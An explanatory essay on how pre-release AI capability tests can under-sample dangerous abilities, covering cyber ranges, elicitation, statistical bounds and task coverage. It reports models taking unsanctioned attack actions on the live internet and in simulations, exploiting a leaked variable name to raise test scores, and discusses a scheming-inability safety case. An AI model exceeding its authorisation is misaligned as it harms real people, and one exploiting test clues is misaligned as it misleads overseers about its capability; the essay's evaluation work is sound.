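# Under-sampling in AI capability tests before release, and what confirmatory testing can correct

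## What does a test before release measure, and what does it sample?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release to find out whether they can do certain dangerous things, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. A capability evaluation is a set of tasks, run under stated conditions, from which testers infer what the model can do. Testers have limited time and money, and the model's users will together try far more than any test team could, so a first round of tests may miss a capability. Under-sampling means testing too few tasks, attempts, computing budgets or set-ups to observe a capability the model has. Confirmatory testing is a second round, broader or deeper than the first, that checks the first round's conclusion.

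Developers run their own tests and publish the results in documents called system cards. Governments also test models when developers let them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 a minister said that it was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced in May 2026 that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The center was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader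 and about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and it no longer publishes its research, as the Associated Press found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Private firms such as the security company Irregular also test new models.

Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. (Google DeepMind has a similar scheme of "critical capability levels" and added a further set of "tracked" levels in April 2026.) In August 2026 OpenAI said that preliminary test results for its unreleased model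 Astra were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. By the launch on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that level, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers.

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need Critical safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four tests for the Critical level, and the model fell short on all of them. On one, which asks the model to predict how well variants of a virus shell will assemble, it scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600. Under-sampling threatens conclusions like this one, where a low score is the reason for applying fewer safeguards. The card describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, since further prompting, additional training or longer runs could bring out more.

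### One evaluation from start to finish

Cyber testing begins with a threat, such as somebody using a model to break into a company's network. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (AISI, 2024) describes this step as risk modelling, in which testers map a route to harm and ask which capabilities would remove a barrier along it. Testing the threat directly would mean attacking real companies, so testers build a proxy, a safe task that calls for the same skills. Much cyber testing uses the "capture the flag" format, which hackers also use for competitions. In this format, the proxy is a computer system with a weakness and a hidden piece of text, the flag, which the model can read only by finding and exploiting the weakness. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's suite has 71 such tasks. They cover skills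 such as attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers put it in a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Capture the Flags* (2026) describes a common arrangement for two public collections of these tasks, in which each model had one tool for running commands on the computer, a second for running Python scripts and a third for submitting a flag. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads that and writes the next command. This continues until the model submits the right flag, uses up its three submissions or runs out of budget.

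The token budget is the most text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens, the word fragments that models work in. Testers set very different budgets. *Capture the Flags* allowed 200,000 tokens, well above what models typically needed for the original challenges and still affordable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, allowed 2.5 million tokens at the two easier difficulty levels and 50 million at the two harder ones, 250 times the budget in *Capture the Flags*.

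Models do not produce the same output every time, so testers repeat each task. Five runs per task is common, and both AISI and *Capture the Flags* used that number. Running 71 tasks five times each takes 355 attempts. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, testing one model on one suite could use nearly 18 billion tokens.

Tests in this format are easy to score because software checks whether the model produced the flag. The score is the share of successful runs, but the rule for counting successes can change it a great deal. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, describes OpenAI's recent system cards as scoring such tasks by "pass@12", which counts a task as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would score 10% on the average of single runs and about 72% under pass@12. Either score may be right for its purpose (an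 attacker can often try twelve times), but the two shouldn't be compared directly.

Mythos Preview captured the flag in 73% of runs on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Comparing this result with a threshold takes judgement. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The definition includes no test score, and a capture-the-flag task tests one skill in isolation on a practice system.

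Testers use harder proxies to narrow the gap between test conditions and real use. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours, and Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software with no planted flaws, in which Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved. In 2024, AISI said it aimed to attach a set of evaluations to every threshold and to define in advance which results would count as crossing it.

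### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability here means what a model can do when a competent user makes a serious effort to get it to do so. A model that fails when asked plainly, but succeeds once it has a command line and a better prompt, has the capability. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. It includes writing prompts that break a problem into steps, supplying tools, drawing several answers and keeping the best, building scaffolds, and sometimes training the model further. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model received on a test and the score it would receive with realistic further effort.

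Propensity is what a model tends to do. When AISI measured Mythos Preview's capability, it directed the model to attack and gave it network access to do so. In a propensity test, testers omit that instruction and see whether the model attacks anyway. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Another model could be just as capable of these attacks but never carry them out unless instructed.

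Tests can confuse unwillingness with inability, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and a refusal can look like a failure to answer. OpenAI's card reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, well below the experts' 80% that served as the threshold. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score was 90%. Astra presumably knew some but not all of the answers it declined to give, which would put its actual ability on those questions somewhere between the two scores. Testers can avoid much of this problem by using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. AISI regards access to such a version as essential.

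Risk depends on the attacker and the safeguards as well as the model's capability. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares what a would-be attacker needs to the rungs of a ladder. Each attacker already has some rungs (money, expertise, materials, access), a model adds more, and the risk depends on how many are still missing. The essay cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-step work at the bench. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect. Safeguards can lower risk without changing capability, as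 when OpenAI restricts who may use Astra's cyber functions.

The rest of the argument is about capability. If a test measures a capability incorrectly, any risk estimate that relies on that test will inherit the error.

### The five things a test samples

Every score depends on which tasks the testers choose, how many attempts and how much computing they allow, how they run the model, and which version they test. Testers see only some of the possibilities for each of these choices, and a small selection could miss a capability the model has.

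- Tasks: a suite with few tasks of a given kind may leave out the ones that the model could do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that its estimates for long cyber tasks rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more.
- Attempts: a model that succeeds now and then may fail on every one of a handful of tries. Had AISI run "The Last Ones" once, and not ten times, it would more likely than not have seen Mythos Preview fail.
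- Computing budgets: a model may be on its way to a solution when the test cuts it off. McFadyen and colleagues compare such a test to assessing a human expert under severe time pressure.
- Ways of running the model: with a poor prompt, a missing tool or a clumsy scaffold, a model may fail at something it could otherwise do.
- Model versions: testers may receive an early checkpoint, a saved state of a model still in development, and the version that reaches users may be more able.

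"Sample" applies only loosely to some parts of a test. Repeated attempts at one task under fixed conditions behave much like random draws, so we can use ordinary statistics to work out how much a run of failures proves. But people choose the tasks and scaffolds for reasons of cost, habit and convenience, rather than drawing them at random from a known population, and no formula gives the resulting error.

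More of one of these five things can't always make up for too little of another. Suppose a model needs about ten million tokens to finish a task. Under a limit of 2.5 million, it will fail every time, whether it makes five attempts or five hundred. Five hundred failures would show only what the model can do with 2.5 million tokens, though they would look like strong evidence that it can't do the task at all. This is perhaps the main reason to treat the five separately.

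### Why a later result may be higher

When a second test gives a higher score than the first, sometimes the first test missed some of the model's ability. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its six longest cyber tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The model solved five every time but was less reliable on the sixth. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. The model and the task hadn't changed, so the model already had the ability, and the token limit had hidden part of it.

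The model or its tools may also have improved in the meantime. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI attributes the improvement to the newer checkpoint, and the result on the second network supports this. The rise from 3 to 6 would be weak evidence by itself, because two equally able models that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in ten attempts roughly a quarter of the time. A better scaffold invented after release can also let an old model do more than it could on the day of the test. Testers can't fairly be blamed for missing that improvement, because the scaffold did not exist when they ran the test.

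The later test may also overstate a model's capability. A score can rise because the testers tuned their prompts on the same tasks they then scored, which AISI guards against by using separate tasks for tuning and scoring. A score can also rise because the model found a clue in the test. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target from groups of five candidates, without being told how many in each group did. Some interim versions of its models worked out that there was exactly one, because a variable name in the test software included "single_true". That hint could raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to biology.

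Testers can distinguish between these explanations by keeping the old version of the model and running it again under the new conditions. If the old version scores higher than before, that suggests the conditions caused the gain, while an unchanged score suggests the model improved. This comparison cannot show whether the new conditions are fair, since a leaked clue would help both versions. To check that, somebody has to read the transcripts of the model's attempts, which is how OpenAI found the telltale variable name.

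## How much does a failed test prove?

A single captured flag is enough to show that a model can do that task, at least under the test conditions, provided it did not find a clue it shouldn't have had. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the capability, it may have been unlucky on that attempt, or the testers may have run it badly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that poor performance does not necessarily mean the underlying competence is absent. Test results therefore give a lower bound on what the model can do.

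Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, go further and argue that tests cannot set an upper bound at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. A success shows that the model has the capability.
2. After a failure, further training, a new scaffold or a new way of using the model can turn the failure into a success.
3. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have got the most out of a model.
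4. So a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

There is good evidence that new methods can turn failures into successes. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. The Naptime project then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with some of the skills a task needs might pick up the rest from material a user provides.

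Testers who don't know a model's limit may still have strong evidence about it. Suppose half of 200 models have a dangerous capability, and a test finds it nine times in ten where it exists. Then 10 of the 100 capable models will fail the test, along with all 100 of the others, so a model that fails has a 10 in 110 chance of being capable, or about 9%. If the test finds the capability only two times in ten, the chance is 80 in 180, or about 44%. How much a failure proves depends on how likely the test was to find the capability if it was there, and more realistic effort by the testers raises that likelihood.

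Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this reply for misuse by people. Testers only have to find more of what a model could do than attackers would, and they may have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only version of the model. Barnett and Thiergart think this is feasible in principle, but that current tests fall well short of it and that testers lose their advantage if someone steals the model. They don't accept the reply for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester had brought out.

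*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security firm's research lab, gives figures for both sides of the dispute. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful output, the odds that the rate of harm is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only about 1.3. If a skilled campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failure would shift the odds ninefold towards the model being safe, though Kaur chose those percentages as an illustration and did not measure them. But a clean result is almost no evidence about whether any method at all could produce the output, however many prompts the testers try.

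Much of the disagreement is therefore about what it means to say a model "can't" do something. A failed test can be strong evidence that the model can't do a task in the set-up tested, but it is almost no evidence that the model would fail in every possible set-up. Defining capability as what a competent user could get from the model with serious effort sets a standard between these two. Under that definition, a failed test is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability the more closely the testers' effort resembled that user's.

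Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because the model did badly on tests of stealth and situational awareness. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether those results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked these abilities on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use. They did not publish numerical odds because the tests overlapped and the probabilities would have been highly subjective.

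### The chance of finding a rare success

For repeated attempts at a single task, the arithmetic is less subjective. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a model that succeeds on 2% of attempts. Ten attempts will reveal the capability only 18% of the time, and a hundred will reveal it 87% of the time. Testers would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. (Giving each attempt more computing may raise p itself, which is a different remedy.)

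A ten-attempt test would probably miss a capability that succeeds about 2% of the time, but users who make 10,000 attempts under the same conditions after release should expect about 200 successes. Those successes matter most where the user can recognise them, as with a working break-in. Someone with 200 correct laboratory protocols among 9,800 faulty ones may not be able to tell which are correct.

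### What zero successes rule out

The same formula can be run backwards. Suppose a model has failed on all n attempts. A 95% upper bound is the success rate at which a run of failures that long would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, the bound is about 26%, and for a hundred it is about 3%. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for a large number of attempts, n. The bound is then roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

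| Attempts, all failed | Chance of having seen a 2% capability | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

These bounds are loose. If a model fails all five of the usual runs on a task, its true success rate could still be nearly 50%. After ten failures and no successes on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the rate could still be almost as high as the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved there. After a hundred straight failures, it could still be about 3%, or roughly 300 successes if 10,000 users each tried once.

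Ruling out even a very low success rate takes many attempts. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, calculates that a detector would have to judge 2,995 human documents without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The same calculation applies to tests for a dangerous capability. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row to be 95% confident that a model would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts on average.

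The bound doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies below it, because that chance also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, as in the example of the 200 models. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave one model the same prompt at two settings of its "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. They saw no harmful outputs at the lower setting and four at the higher one. A bound calculated from the lower setting would have been correct for that setting but a poor guide to the higher one.

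### Why repeats on one task count for less

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent. Five runs on one task aren't independent evidence about a model's ability on tasks of that kind, because a model that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks and 1 if they always have the same result. When testers run each task m times, the usual correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For twenty tasks run five times each, with an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 runs are worth about 33 independent ones. If all 100 runs fail, the correction raises the upper bound on the success rate from 3% to about 9%.

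This correction was designed for averages and gives only a rough answer when every run has failed. The exact answer depends on how the model's success rate varies between tasks. Suppose each task is either impossible for the model or one it solves half the time, which gives a correlation close to 0.5. Then the upper bound on its average success rate is about 7%. Up to 14% of tasks could be solvable, and the test would still have had a 5% chance of including none of them or failing every run on those it included. Running the same twenty tasks fifty times each would barely lower the 14% figure. Running a hundred different tasks once each would lower it to about 6%, with the same number of runs as the original test.

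These figures treat the tasks as random draws, which they rarely are. Repeating a task is still the right choice when the question is about that particular task, such as a specific attack.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on checking AI evaluation systems, gives a real example of how much the unit of counting matters. An evaluator made no false admissions across 20 components, which puts an upper bound of 13.9% on its error rate. Counting each component separately under each of several operating conditions turns the same results into 54 clean trials and lowers the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the 54 trials as descriptive. Testers of dangerous capabilities must also choose what to count, and counting every run will usually make a test look stronger than it was.

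### The hardest task solved

Testers often summarise a model's ability by the hardest task it completed. This would tend to underestimate the limit of its ability even if luck played no part in any attempt.

Suppose tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, and the model can do everything up to a ceiling and nothing above it. Five tasks in the suite fall below the ceiling, spread uniformly at random, and the model solves all five. They divide the distance from zero to the ceiling into six gaps of equal average length, so the hardest task solved lies, on average, at 5/6 of the ceiling. If the ceiling were at tasks that take a person twelve hours, the hardest task solved would take a person ten hours on average. With n solvable tasks, the fraction is n/(n + 1), so the average error shrinks as the suite grows, but the hardest task solved always underestimates the ceiling.

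Multiplying the observed maximum by 6/5 could correct for this, but only if the tasks are spread evenly. Most suites have many easy tasks and few hard ones. If a suite has no tasks between two hours and twenty hours long, its results can't show where in that range a model's ceiling lies.

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) extend this reasoning to a testing programme that has to keep up as models improve. They place dangers on a scale, y, from mild to severe, and estimate a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects. Their "test sensitivity", r(y), describes how strongly the tests cover each part of the scale. It is a rate per unit of danger, so it can exceed 1, unlike the sensitivity of a medical test, which is the share of true cases the test catches.

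If the model's true level is T, the chance that the tests detect nothing above some lower level y is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to T

The formula uses the sum of the sensitivity between the two levels. As that sum grows, the chance of missing everything in between falls exponentially. If the sensitivity is k at every level, the estimate is about 1/k too low on average.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with a danger threshold at 5. In their weaker programme, where the figures imply a sensitivity of 0.5 per unit, the chance that evaluators still haven't noticed the crossing when a model reaches level 10 is just under 10%. They then suppose that evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The total sensitivity between the threshold and the model's level is then only 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 =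 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. A programme four times as sensitive below level 6 keeps the chance near 10% despite the same lack of hard tests, because it covers the levels just above the threshold so well. If the threshold is above the level where sensitivity drops, the chance of a miss is more than 80% in both programmes.

These numbers come from invented sensitivities, and Bova and colleagues say that real ones are hard to infer from published evaluations. They also assume that danger has one dimension, that tests never raise false alarms, and that a model's chance of passing an easier test does not depend on whether it failed the harder ones. The last assumption seems the most doubtful, because a clumsy scaffold can make a model fail at every level at once. More tests with the same scaffold would then help much less than the formula suggests. Their statistical model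 is still useful for deciding where to add tests, since it shows why a programme needs them on both sides of a threshold.

### Estimating what the test did not show

Some statistical methods estimate what testers missed from the pattern of what they saw. One began in ecology, where a naturalist who has caught many species only once can infer that many more remain uncaught. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea, known as Good–Turing estimation, in 1953. In 1976, Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used a related method to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down.

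Let n₁ be the number of items seen exactly once, n₂ the number seen exactly twice, and so on. In its simplest form, the method predicts that a second sample as large as the first will contain n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − … new items. Predictions for much larger samples become very unstable, so statisticians use a smoothed version that limits the weight of the later terms.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the smoothed method to nine language models. They asked each model 30,000 times to name twenty mathematical theorems, checked the answers against reference sources such as Wikipedia, merged duplicates and counted how often each theorem came up. They did the same for human diseases, with 3,000 requests for fifty names each. Then they estimated how many new items would appear if they asked a hundred times more questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had named 868 valid theorems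 and GPT-4o had named 702, but the estimated total was higher for GPT-4o (1,189) than for GPT-3.5 Turbo (1,064). A larger share of GPT-4o's theorems had come up only rarely, which suggested that it could name more that had not yet appeared.

Li and colleagues report that models typically express 20% to 50% of what they know, but their figures vary more widely than that. On theorems, seven of the nine models had already named more than half of their estimated total. The lowest shares came mostly from other tasks, such as retrieving medical documents. The longest extrapolations are also the least certain. The researchers checked their method by hiding part of the data and predicting it from the rest, and the predictions were close. But those checks extended only to three times the observed sample, while the headline estimates extend to a hundred times.

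This method would be hard to use for most dangerous capabilities. It needs separate items that testers can count and verify, and Li and colleagues point out that naming a theorem isn't the same as understanding it. It also needs some successes. If a model fails every attempt, n₁, n₂ and all the other counts are zero, and so is the estimate of what remains unseen. The method might suit a question such as how many different software flaws a model can find, once it has found a few dozen. Even then, the estimate would depend on the prompt, because clearer instructions raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total.

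In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn from failed prompts by measuring how close each came to succeeding. A prompt that fails when tried once may succeed one time in a thousand. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and estimate it by sampling many outputs or from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. Small probabilities add up over many prompts. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

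Their forecasts use extreme-value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the score of the most dangerous prompt in a set of n should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of n. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to many more prompts.

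Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions concerning 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts, not just the most dangerous ones, was too low 72% of the time. This is an improvement because underestimates are the more serious error in a safety test, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin.

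The experiments mainly measured whether a model would give an answer it had been trained to refuse, which reflects its propensity and safeguards more than its capability. The method would be harder to apply to a long cyber attack, because testers can't simply read off the probability that a 32-step attack will succeed. The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but real attackers change their approach when something fails.

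Such forecasts also come with no guarantee, as Nazeri and colleagues point out. Their own method searches the possible outputs to one prompt for harmful ones and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The sum can never exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a guaranteed bound, but again only a lower one.

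## What does a narrow choice of tasks leave out?

Testers learn little about the tasks they left out, no matter how many times they repeat the ones they chose. When a model fails the chosen proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it is unlikely to be dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind that conclusion.

One assumption behind a narrow choice of tasks is that the list of threats is complete. With enough expert help, testers may be able to find every route to harm that human attackers would find, but a model acting on its own may notice routes that no human has thought of.

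Using a proxy task also assumes that the proxy tracks the threat. A model's failure on the task is reassuring only if the dangerous act requires the skill being tested and testers made a serious effort to get the model to succeed. For example, if a model fails to break into websites, that is some reassurance about attackers who need to break into a website, but none about an attacker who gets in with a stolen password. A proxy can also make a model look more dangerous than it is.

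Developers also use tests to anticipate dangerous abilities in future models. They look for a precursor, an ability that should appear before the dangerous one. A precursor gives useful warning only if the dangerous ability depends on it and the gap between the two is wide enough for testers to notice the first before the second arrives. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities probably come in a predictable order, such as basic programming before writing complicated code with a hidden back door. But they say nobody can currently predict how wide such a gap will be, or whether there will be one.

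All-or-nothing scoring can delay the warning. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as "The Last Ones" does, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently. It will finish about 3% of its attempts, so a test of ten attempts would probably show no success at all. At 99% per step, it will finish 72%. A steady improvement at every step would therefore look like a sudden new ability. Counting completed steps would show the improvement earlier. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps of "The Last Ones", though it never finished the attack, while Mythos Preview averaged 22.

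Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development of high-risk systems when the developers can't. Applying that rule strictly today would halt a lot of work because, by their own account, nobody can yet justify several of the assumptions. A doubtful assumption weakens a test result without making it worthless, and the extent depends on what the testers left out.

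### Threats and routes nobody listed

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI has usually had experts build its ranges with weaknesses arranged in a sequence, so a model succeeds by finding the planned route. *RangeFactory*, a 2026 paper on building ranges automatically, notes that existing benchmarks of this kind depend on a few fixed scenarios. A model that is good at finding weaknesses nobody planted has little chance to show it on such a range.

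AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It simulates the hardened network of a company doing sensitive research, and the model's only instruction is to gain control of the research section. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had done so by routes it had not deliberately placed there, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. None of AISI's earlier ranges had produced this behaviour, perhaps partly because a planted route rarely requires it.

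The test was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an error in the router's settings that let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could skip breaking in through the outer machines. The range also had no human defenders, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. These results therefore don't show that the models could beat a well-defended company. But the router error is a good example of an incomplete list, because security specialists built this small network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, and it still contained a way in that they hadn't intended.

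Testers can also miss a whole kind of harm. In another evaluation, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These actions reflect propensity more than capability, but testers who recorded only whether the model solved the challenge would have missed them.

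### Tasks that are too easy to show the limit

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. Testers fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer, then find the length at which the curve crosses that rate. If the model solves nearly every task in the suite, which statisticians call a ceiling effect, its success rate hardly falls and the crossing point could be almost anywhere above the longest task.

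The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite of self-contained tasks would take an expert 12 hours. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was solving all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI could still estimate the model's time horizon, but with a very wide margin of error on the upper side. A longer task, "The Last Ones", showed a limit that the narrow suite could not. It would take a person about 20 hours, and a newer version of the same model still failed it four times in ten.

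METR, a research non-profit, has the same problem with its software tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, as The Decoder reported, so a different result on one of them changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within four months, Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what the suite could measure.

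With so few long tasks, the result depends heavily on which ones the testers happened to pick. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose another model behaves the same way on 16-hour tasks, and testers draw five at random. There is a 13% chance of drawing none of the tasks it always solves, and the same chance of drawing none of those it always fails.

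Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a model's measured capability can depend on the choice of tasks. The model solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, but averaged 59% on a suite of complete attack scenarios. On real software and hardware, it solved 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that human labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

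Testers can add harder tasks, but these may not stay hard for long. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any success rate above about 78%, by the same calculation that gives the upper bound after a run of failures. Testers can't distinguish the two Astra models by success rate on this range, but the models differ in speed. Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

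A full score on an easy suite leaves the limit of the model's ability unknown. Testers risk underestimating the model if they assume it can do nothing harder than the suite's hardest task. If the threshold lies above that task, no score on the suite can show that the model is below the threshold.

### Getting stuck on the wrong step

Cooling Tower is an AISI range that simulates an attack on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, though AISI's report does not give the number of attempts. The model got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections, and AISI said the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

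A model's chance of finishing the range is its chance of getting through the IT sections multiplied by its chance of then succeeding at the industrial part. If it almost never gets through the IT sections, it will almost never finish, whether its chance on the industrial part is 5% or 95%. The April result was therefore almost no evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems.

In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint that did better on "The Last Ones" also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges both times, and the change it reported was the model. The three successes show that the newer checkpoint could do the industrial part at least sometimes, but its success rate on that part is unclear. The rate would be 30% if all ten attempts got that far and 75% if only four did.

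It is also unclear whether the April version already had this skill. Training may have improved the model's work on industrial systems, or only the IT skills it needed to reach them. Testers could find out by starting the April version at the beginning of the industrial part. Mathur reported that AISI plans something similar for the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

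Testing many routes also helps. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that assembles single weaknesses into complete networks, and a benchmark of 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. The ranges vary in attack length, network size and how much the model is told at the start. Models were much better at the early break-ins than at carrying an attack through several parts of a network. With hundreds of routes, testers can tell whether a model failed because the attack was long or because it contained one awkward step, which they can't do with one fixed route.

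### Construct validity

These are all problems of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. A test with good construct validity covers all the important parts of an ability and depends as little as possible on anything else.

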